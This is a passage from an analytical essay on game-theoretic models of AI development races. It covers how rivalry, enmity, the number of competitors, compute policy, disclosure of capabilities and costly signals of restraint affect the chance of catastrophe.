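Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in a journal in 2016. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a rival's success is worth 1 − e,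 and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The variable e measures enmity, from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. (Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less, and found that more knowledge can increase the danger.) The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so it would expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It stays back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means as long as

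s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't make it worthwhile for the follower to overtake, which is Δ/e, capped at 1. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2, but it expects the same payoff from the leader's 50% chance of success. The table gives the chance of disaster for other values.

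| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The follower never wins in this model, and all the danger comes from the leader reducing safety to stay ahead. When enmity is below 1, this is the safest of several equilibria. In the example, a follower that took no precautions would force the leader to lower its safety to 0.3. However, the follower would regret this choice if it won, because its AI would be certain to fail.

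With more teams, the runner-up is more likely to be close behind the leader. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving enmity lowers the two-team average to 42%. Doubling the range of capabilities has the same effect, because it makes skill matter more relative to haste.

Whereas the model above counts only the winner's precautions, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every competitor fields a system and that the least restrained one determines the danger to everyone. A competitor with tighter limits than its rival then gains by loosening them, since the rival has already exposed everyone to the risk. In any equilibrium where competitors don't randomise, they all have the same limits, and the competitor that values victory most determines which limits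 can last.

In this version, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on decisiveness, m. Suppose the chance of catastrophe rises one for one with a system's strength, and the gain from winning is only a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe. A lone developer would then take no risk, but by Polborn's condition, the safest equilibrium between two rivals carries a 2% chance of catastrophe when m is 1 and a 19% chance when m is 10.

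Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar effect in a model of three companies that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. In the baseline, they put 50% into research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Halving decisiveness cuts the research share to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Doubling it raises the research share to its 95% ceiling and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

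### When a follower gambles

A state that is behind may also deploy the AI it has and hope that nothing goes wrong. Governments have traded safety for performance before. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a war. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives this example. It is a preliminary paper on when states deploy a technology before learning to control it.

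In their model, two states learn about a technology in three steps, with some chance of advancing in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it has reached the second step, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version offers the best chance of winning and the highest chance of a disaster that hurts both states. A state at the third step has mastered the technology and runs no risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is again enmity.

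A simple calculation shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Compared with waiting, it is better off by e, its level of enmity, if it wins, and worse off by 1 − e if there is a disaster. Deploying is therefore the better choice when enmity is above 0.5. If the follower is further behind and has only a 2% chance of winning, enmity has to exceed 0.83. If it draws level, it can deploy an equally powerful system that it understands better, at a risk of perhaps 1%, and it also has a fair chance of winning safely by waiting.

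The full model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives the same pattern. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. A highly hostile follower that is closer to the leader in capability cuts corners on safety, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. The leader may respond to such a follower by taking more risk, to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster.

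In the table above, by contrast, a narrower gap never makes anyone safer. The two models give different results because in Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so a follower cannot win by luck. That assumption suits a contest to train the most capable system, where the better-equipped state usually finishes first. The other model, in which chance affects who wins, suits military uses such as an untested cyberweapon, which might work even if the other side has a better one.

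Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the follower can hold back, and above 20% both can wait, then use the weaker version if they draw level. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful versions. Further advances would reduce the danger, because the states could not respond by becoming any less cautious. These figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium, so they show the states at their most careful.

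In Gan's model, companies offset only part of a safety gain. When each is forced to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, they raise research from 50% to 75%, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%. Whether safety research backfires therefore depends on how much the competitors were holding back to begin with, since two states that already deploy everything they have can only become safer.

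### More competitors for the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it.

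A simpler model than theirs reproduces both effects. Suppose n equal competitors each put a share v of their resources into speed. A competitor's chance of winning is proportional to v³, and if it wins, the chance of doom is v. Success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and doom costs everyone 1. Reaching AGI is then worth (1 − v) − v, or 1 − 2v, to the winner. Setting the gain from a little more speed equal to its cost gives

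v = 3(n − 1)/(5n − 3).

| Competitors | Share spent on speed | Value of reaching AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 53% | −0.06 |
| 5 | 55% | −0.09 |

With four competitors, each would be better off if AGI were impossible. But if the other three carry on, a competitor that drops out still faces a 53% chance of doom, so its expected payoff is −0.53. If it stays in, its expected payoff is −0.41, because it might win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm faces the risk of doom whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different mathematical method and also finds a "suicide region", in which firms invest as fast as possible in projects they expect to leave them worse off.

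This result explains how the head of an AI company could sincerely warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and keep building, but it does not show that any company is in that position. The critical number of competitors in the simple model is three only because the loss from doom equals the gain from success and a small lead considerably raises the chance of winning. If the chance of winning were proportional to v instead of v³, no number of competitors would push the value of AGI below zero.

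In Polborn's earlier paper, by contrast, two rivals are the worst case, and extra ones make everyone more careful because each makes it less likely that a slightly stronger system will change who wins. But Polborn's condition implies that two rivals are worse than three only if winning is worth less than avoiding catastrophe. If a government sees defeat as worse than the disaster it is risking, a third competitor increases recklessness.

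In Gan's model, each company has its own computing power, so a newcomer adds resources to the industry. If the industry's total danger at a given speed stays fixed, two companies put 11% into research, three put in 50% and four reach the ceiling. If each newcomer instead adds its own danger, each company may slow down as the number of companies grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one company to five.

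A fixed pool is a reasonable model of one country dividing a limited supply of chips among its companies. It fits two governments less well, because either can raise its budget in response to the other. These models therefore support merging laboratories within a country more strongly than they support any conclusion about how many countries should have AGI projects.

### Subsidies, export controls and the price of compute

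Governments influence the race partly through compute, the chips and electricity that AI runs on. In 2022 the United States subsidised domestic chip factories and tightened its limits on chip exports to China, while China funded its own chip industry.

In the contest with m at 1, each state spends V/4 even if the price of compute changes for both. If the price halves, each buys twice as much compute and has the same chance of winning as before. If an export control doubles only the follower's costs, each state spends about 22 instead of 25, the follower gets less than half as much compute as before, and the leader wins two-thirds of the time.

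A wider gap also makes the world safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, provided the control does not make the follower more hostile. If a control widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.36 but raises enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Safety improves only if the gap grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

According to Stafford and colleagues, the effect of a control depends on how far behind it leaves the follower. It might put the follower so far behind that it gives up, or turn a level competitor into one that gambles. Outsiders could sometimes reduce the risk by helping the follower catch up or by helping the leader pull away, but Stafford and colleagues caution against relying on this and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than manipulating the gap. That seems right, since a government would need to know the follower's capability and hostility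 quite accurately to tell whether to narrow the gap or widen it.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model compute prices directly. Competitors buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows with compute to the power β. Safety, measured as the odds against a disaster, grows with compute to the power α but falls as performance rises, at a rate θ. A high θ means that more capable systems are much harder to make safe. For identical competitors, dearer compute increases safety if

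θ > α/β

and reduces it otherwise.

To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds against a disaster are 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of safety. If each competitor doubles its compute for both purposes, the odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). They fall to 3.4 to 1 (77%) if θ is 1.5, and rise to 4.8 to 1 (83%) if θ is 0.5. Competitors will also shift compute between the two purposes, so Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibria for many sets of parameters. The rule held in all of them, though they did not prove it.

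Anyone who wants to tax compute to improve safety is therefore assuming that performance grows faster than safety as compute increases. Jensen and colleagues cite one 2022 finding against this, that helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. The finding is weak evidence about systems capable of causing a catastrophe, because nobody had built one.

Subsidising one competitor's compute can improve safety more than charging every competitor the same price. If the subsidy is large enough, the others cannot compete, and the subsidised competitor can spend its cheap compute on safety. The chance of a safe outcome then approaches 100%. Smaller subsidies can reduce safety, because they improve performance without ending the race. The result also assumes a fixed prize. A state that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake would still hurry after its rivals had dropped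 out.

The best recipient of a moderate subsidy depends on θ. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the more productive competitor relieves the pressure on it, so it spends more on safety. When θ is low and any competitor's system could cause the disaster, the same subsidy pushes the weaker competitor to spend less on safety, so it is better to subsidise the weaker one. When θ is very high, it is best not to subsidise anyone.

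Helping the more careful state is not reliably the right choice either. Jensen and colleagues find that if two competitors differ only in how much they fear a disaster, subsidizing the less careful one is often safer. The less careful competitor can cut fewer corners once it is ahead, while the more careful one would cut few corners even if it were behind. This finding is hard to turn into policy, because a state could get the subsidy by appearing reckless.

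Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add the number of competitors to these conditions. In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources also reduce the risk of doom, because each firm can increase both safety and speed. Above a critical number of firms, more resources increase that risk. A limit on compute could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry and lower it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a case for a cautious public project.

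### When safety helps, and when following pays

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, like most of their successors, assume that precautions slow a competitor down. In their score, c − s, each unit of safety takes away one unit of progress. If it took away only half a unit, the leader could choose twice as much safety without falling behind, and in the worked example it would take every precaution. If safety raised the score, every team would choose full safety and competition would do no harm. Jensen and colleagues allow for this possibility with a negative θ, and give self-driving cars as an example, since few people would buy one that performed well but crashed.

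*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that much AI safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to spend a good deal on safety. But the paper also finds that AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but not when it carries a small chance of disaster. It therefore seems fair to assume a trade-off between speed and safety for catastrophic risks, but not for everyday accidents. A modeller who estimates θ from ordinary product failures will set it too low. Safety knowledge may also grow regardless of what competitors spend, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where a safety threshold rises steadily for reasons outside the race.

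The models are just as sensitive to what the loser gets. If the loser could copy enough of the winner's AI to gain 60 while the winner gained 100, the prize in the contest would be 40, and with m at 1 each state would spend 10 instead of 25. Gan considers the extreme case in which every company publishes its research findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger they all share, so they cut research from 50% of their computing power to an average of 0.06%. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings. To get the same effect, two rival governments would have to share their findings with each other, so the leader would give up its lead.

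If following were better than leading, V would be negative and neither state would spend anything, just as neither would race in the RAND model. The contest formula is no use in that case because it always produces a winner, whereas two real governments could wait for each other for years.

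## Deciding what to disclose about capabilities

The safety calculations so far have assumed that each state knows how capable its rival is, but real governments know only part of this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that analysts can estimate a rival's data-centre capacity from satellite images and other open sources. They have far more trouble telling which algorithms run there and what the resulting systems can do. A state can therefore hide much of its capability and has to decide how much to disclose.

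### When states know less

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compare races in which capabilities are unknown to everyone, known privately or known publicly. They start from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a state's score is its capability minus its safety. Each of two states draws its capability at random from an even range between 0 and μ, and both know the range. A state's expected payoff is

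(own safety × own chance of winning) + (1 − enmity) × (rival's safety × rival's chance of winning).

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the state with the lower score can sometimes win. A state whose score is higher by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is decisiveness. (This formula differs from the one for the spending contest, so the values of m are not comparable.) With m at 5, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the higher score always wins.

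That extreme case is the easiest to solve. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, so a state gains nothing from its rival's success.

If neither state knows even its own capability, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise that chance by about 5 percentage points, but it would also add 10 points to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the state was going to win anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither state has a reason to reduce safety and both take every precaution.

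Now suppose each state knows its own capability, x, and expects a rival of capability y to choose a safety level of y/2. The rival's score is then also y/2. A state that chooses safety s has a score of x − s and beats every rival whose capability is below 2(x − s), so it wins with probability x − s. Its expected payoff is s(x − s), which is greatest when s is x/2. So in equilibrium each state sets its safety at half its capability.

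If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap between them, up to a maximum of 1, as in the last section.

For example, a leader with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6 under private information, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the states then learn each other's capabilities and the follower is at 1.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the follower is at 0.4, the leader raises its safety to 0.8 and the chance falls to 20%. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe these as opposing effects of information, since states compete less when they learn they are far apart and give up safety to win when they learn they are close.

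The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the average chance of disaster over all the pairs of capabilities that might occur.

| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Unknown to all | Known privately | Known publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information can be a hazard, and the rows with enmity at 1 show why. When each state knows only its own capability, only a weak state cuts many corners, and it wins only if its rival is also weak. Even two very strong states will cut corners if capabilities are public and theirs are close. As the range of capabilities widens, pairs of weak states become rare much faster than closely matched pairs do.

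In the last row, public information is safer than private information, which Armstrong and colleagues point out can happen. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run only from 0 to 1, a public gap of 0.5 is enough for the leader to take every precaution, whereas under private information no state takes them all. Public information therefore leads more pairs of states to add precautions than to drop them. This exception needs a narrow range of capabilities as well as low enmity. If capabilities run from 0 to 4, private information is safer again even with enmity at 0.5, with a chance of disaster of about 5%, compared with 12% under public information.

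### How decisiveness changes the verdict

The warning also depends on the higher score always winning. When it does, two nearly equal states fight over a sliver of performance that settles everything. When luck matters too, the sliver is worth less. With enmity at 1, a state's best safety level in the public case is

1 / (m × the rival's chance of winning),

again up to a maximum of 1. Two equal states each win half the time, so each chooses 2/m, which is 0.2 when m is 10, 0.4 when m is 5 and full safety when m is 2.

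Less decisive races are much safer when the rivals have similar capabilities, but can be slightly more dangerous when they are far apart. In the example with the leader at 1.2, lowering m to 5 cuts the chance of disaster from 90% to 59% if the follower is at 1.1. If the follower is at 0.4, the chance rises from 20% to 30%, because the follower, which takes few precautions, now wins about a quarter of the time.

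Under private information, the danger falls more slowly as m falls. A state that knows only its own capability expects its rival to be some distance away, so a moderate change in m has little effect on its chance of winning or its choice of safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6 and less dangerous below that. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. In the limit where the higher score always wins, the formulas give a danger of about 49% at these values under both public and private information, so secrecy no longer has an advantage.

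Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too. The danger then rises in all three cases, because each state's own precautions do less to protect it and so it takes fewer of them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is safer in the early stages of a technology, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy is safer near the end. A government would struggle to follow this advice because it would have to know m, which nobody has measured for AI, and because it can't make its rival forget what it published earlier in the race. The case in which nobody knows anything is always at least as safe as private information, but no government can choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that position because they knew their resources but not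 how hard AI would be, though a state that runs hundreds of tests on its systems is no longer in it.

### Overestimating a rival

In models with private information, a state does not know its rival's exact capability but does know the true range from which it is drawn. Real governments can get that range wrong. During the Second World War the United States did not know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, and Manhattan Project scientists said that fear of Germany catching up pushed them to put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. Germany never built a bomb, and in 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done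 nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

If the leader in the example makes the same mistake and believes the follower is at 1.1 when it is at 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 90% instead of 20%. The mistake may hurt the follower too. With enmity at 0.5, correcting the leader's belief would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 1 and the follower's expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.5, so a follower that is far behind would want to prove that it is. Wartime Germany had no such motive, because its enmity was close to 1 and proof of weakness would have helped an enemy that was already bombing it.

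However, the case is less clear than it first looks. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, the former American defence analyst, who noted that the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Fear of a German bomb cannot explain those risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat the physicists' growing confidence as a sign of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and by 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take. But growing confidence that a bomb is possible makes the project more attractive whether or not a small lead would decide the race.

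The missile race of the 1950s has a similar problem. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest and credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. That may be right, but the United States built most of the more than 1,000 missiles it had by 1965 after learning that it was ahead.

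Their evidence that publicity is dangerous between close rivals is Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched publicly in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority but now hurried it, and the first American satellite followed within four months. They contrast this with South Africa, which secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. The contrast is weak because South Africa had no neighbour close to having its own bomb.

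### The unravelling argument

Emery-Xu and colleagues fix in advance what the states know. A state with something to disclose must also consider what its rival will infer from silence, and economists have a well-known argument that staying silent brings no advantage. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may say nothing, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Sellers foresee this, so they state the true number.

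Suppose each state's best AI system is equally likely to score 1, 2, 3 or 4 on a test, and each state wants to look as capable as possible. If every state stayed silent, rivals would assume the average, 2.5, so states with a 3 or a 4 would do better to publish their scores. Rivals would then assume that the silent states average 1.5, so states with a 2 would publish as well. Only states with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and rivals could infer their score from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling, and it requires no law or treaty.

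*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result for salesmen and for firms dealing with regulators, and states two of the conditions it depends on. Communication must be costless, and the audience must be able to tell when somebody is withholding information. Grossman's version also requires that anyone can check the claims for free. The example with the four scores implicitly assumes a further condition, that every state wants to be taken for a 4.

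### Why states stay silent

None of these conditions holds between states. Grossman notes that a patient cannot verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Khrushchev's claim that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages was of the same kind. An AI test score looks more precise, but to verify it a rival government would need to know which system produced it, how much human help the system had and how many worse results went unreported. Finding out might take inspectors, and inspections would require an agreement between the states. The rival may not be able to interpret silence either, since a state that publishes nothing may have a weak system, a strong one or no test results. Even an honest disclosure may be out of date, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a lag.

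States also disagree about what counts as good news. *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests that firms, defendants and politicians often keep quiet, even though audiences suspect the worst, because they are uncertain what the audience wants. A leader in AI is in much the same position, since a high score may lead a distant follower to give up but a close one to cut corners on safety. Kocourek, in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that a firm has a reason to reveal a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one.

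In the earlier example, suppose each state knows its own capability and must choose between mutual secrecy and mutual openness before it learns its rival's. With enmity at 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2, a state at 1.2 expects a payoff of 0.36 under secrecy and 0.35 under openness. A state at 2, the strongest possible, expects 1 under secrecy and 0.75 under openness, because a rival known to be close would force it to take risks. States at 1 or below expect the same payoff either way. Unravelling starts with the strongest states, which lose the most from openness in this example.

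Disclosure may also give away methods. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a peacetime trade-off between revealing a secret military capability for political advantage and hiding it so that it still works in a war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to devise countermeasures. In *Article Review 145*, a review of their article, Holmes (2020) objects that a state can do both. For example, it can show that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret.

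An AI developer can do something similar by publishing a proof without the system that found it. But just knowing that something is possible can be valuable to a rival. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's report that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

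Finally, a state that reveals where its AI is and how strong it has become tells its rival what to attack and how urgently. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) shows that states have reasons to keep their exact strength uncertain, even though the uncertainty creates a risk of war. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) finds that peace prevails when rivals can see perfectly whether a state is investing in arms, because the threat of a preventive war deters the investment. But when rivals can't see this, they may attack because they suspect the state is arming.

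### Warnings that also advertise

A state or company may want to warn of a danger without revealing its own progress, and Ding asks when this is possible. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and the company began helping defenders fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Anthropic also published benchmark results, but Ding's model leaves those out to isolate what a competitor can infer from the warning alone.

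In the model, a laboratory with verifiable evidence of a danger either publishes it or stays silent. Defenders use a published warning to reduce the risk of an accident, but a rival also sees it and decides whether to speed up, which raises the risk. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. Publishing is worth 4 to a laboratory before costs, and the cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other loses 1.

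If every laboratory published a warning, the rival would always speed up. But then only 8% of advanced laboratories would publish, against 25% of the others. Only 44% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, too few to make speeding up worthwhile. In equilibrium, 18% of advanced laboratories and 28% of the others publish, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The advanced laboratories, whose systems are the most worrying, are less likely to publish than the others, even though their evidence is just as good.

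Paying laboratories to publish warnings can make an accident more likely. In Ding's model, when the value of publishing rises from 4 to 7, more laboratories publish, but the rival speeds up every time, and the risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could publish. Without such payments, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because a laboratory that would share in the harm from an accident keeps quiet when a warning would make one more likely. When the value of publishing is 4, adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the share of public warnings that lead the rival to speed up from 61% to 8%, and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

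Confidential reporting looks like the most useful idea here, but it is easier for companies than for governments. Two companies in one country can report to the same agency, but if an American laboratory finds a flaw in software that Chinese hospitals also use, some of the defenders it has to warn are in the rival state.

### Transparency about what?

Different disclosures have different effects, so representing a state's transparency as a single variable is a common modelling error. Publishing the size of a computing cluster changes what a rival believes about the state's resources, while publishing a test score changes the rival's estimate of the capability gap. Publishing methods narrows the gap itself and may also reduce the prize for winning, as it did in Gan's model of companies that share their research. Evidence of a danger changes how dangerous racing seems. These effects can counteract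 each other, so a model in which transparency makes a race safer supports only the kind of disclosure it includes, made to the audience it assumes.

It is also a mistake to treat information about a rival's capability as information about its aims. Every state in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues knows its rival's enmity exactly. In the last section, a leader that was ahead by 0.3 ran a 70% chance of disaster when enmity was 1 and none when it was 0.2. An outsider could not learn which of these to expect from any amount of test data. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb, where the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks if it had been racing Britain. Uncertainty about aims therefore needs a separate variable, and it matters most when a rival promises restraint. Secrecy about capabilities can be a problem even then, because it makes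 trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues concede.

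## Judging whether a promise of restraint will be believed

A state that would restrain if its rival did must still judge whether the rival will. In the stag hunt from the section on payoffs, a state gets 6 if both states restrain, 4.6 if it races alone, 3 if both race and 1.4 if it restrains alone. Suppose the leader thinks the follower will restrain with probability p. Compared with racing, restraint gains the leader 1.4 if the follower also restrains and loses it 1.6 if the follower races. Restraint is the better choice when 1.4p is at least 1.6(1 − p), so the leader has to think there is at least a 53% chance that the follower will restrain.

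### What moves the threshold

For any stag hunt, let R be the payoff when both restrain, T the payoff from racing alone, P the payoff when both race and S the payoff from restraining alone. A state should restrain when

p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

P − S is what a state loses by trusting a rival that races, and R − T is what it loses by racing against a rival that would have held back. With the payoffs of Abraham and colleagues, the threshold is simply the value of racing divided by the shared risk:

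p ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

In the example this is 1.6/3, or about 53%. If c rises to 5, the threshold falls to 32%. If c falls to 2, the threshold rises to 80%, and if c falls below 1.6, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which no amount of trust is enough. Making second place more attractive also lowers the threshold, to 40% if B rises from 2 to 4 while c stays at 3. If a second racer adds a further danger of 1, the threshold falls to 30%, because joining a race is then less attractive.

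The payoffs that Roussel and colleagues use for two equally capable states give a similar range. The threshold is 79% when losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and 20% when it is five times as bad. Evidence of danger can therefore partly replace trust, provided the state that has to restrain itself believes the evidence.

The probability in these formulas is the chance that the rival will restrain itself. This is lower than the chance that it means well, because a well-meaning follower will still race if it distrusts the leader. Suppose the leader is 70% sure that the follower prefers mutual restraint, and 70% sure that such a follower would trust it. The chance of restraint is then 49%, and the leader races. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three problems. Mistrust is doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities,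 misunderstanding is uncertainty about what each side believes about the other, and misperception is seeing a rival's actions imperfectly. Each problem needs a different remedy, since a state that has proved its good intentions may still appear to be racing in a satellite image.

### Gestures that a racer would not make

Kydd defines trust as the probability, in a state's estimation, that its rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he argues that a state can raise this probability through costly signals, actions that an untrustworthy state would find too expensive or risky to copy. His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

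*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes the version of his model in which two states play twice, usually for lower stakes the first time. Each state is either benign, with stag hunt payoffs, or hostile, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. It knows its own type but not its rival's. After the first round, each state sees what the other did and revises its beliefs about the other's type.

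The payoffs used so far fit this structure. Suppose c is 3 for a benign state and 1 for a hostile one. Compared with mutual racing, either type gains 1.6 by racing alone and loses 1.6 by restraining alone, while mutual restraint is worth 3 to the benign state and 1 to the hostile one. A state that is hostile in this sense may bear its rival no ill will and just worry less about disaster.

Suppose each state thinks the other has a 30% chance of being benign. That is below 53%, so both would race in a single round. Now suppose they first play a smaller round, such as choosing whether to briefly halt one kind of training. The table gives each type's expected total over both rounds, assuming that rivals treat first-round restraint as proof of good intentions and that other benign states show restraint.

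| Stakes of first round, relative to second | Benign: restrains | Benign: races | Hostile: restrains | Hostile: races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.96 | −1.16 | 0.96 |

When the stakes in the earlier round are 0.1, a hostile state also shows restraint, because a small sacrifice now lets it exploit a trusting rival later. Its rival therefore can't tell it from a benign state. At stakes of 2, even a benign state finds restraint too risky. At 0.5, only benign states show restraint, so two of them can recognise each other and show restraint again in the main round.

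Kydd argues that such a middle range always exists, however low trust is. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst of each other, doubt that it exists in practice. The example supports Kydd. With trust at 30%, the first round has to be between 0.37 and 1.29 times as important as the second, and with trust at 10%, between 0.11 and 0.23 times. But two governments that cannot measure each other's trust would find it hard to stay within so narrow a range, and in AI a "small" first round might turn out to decide the race.

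Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for money. Medium stakes worked best, as Kydd predicts, but even then only a little over 40% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. Low initial trust also did more harm than his argument implies.

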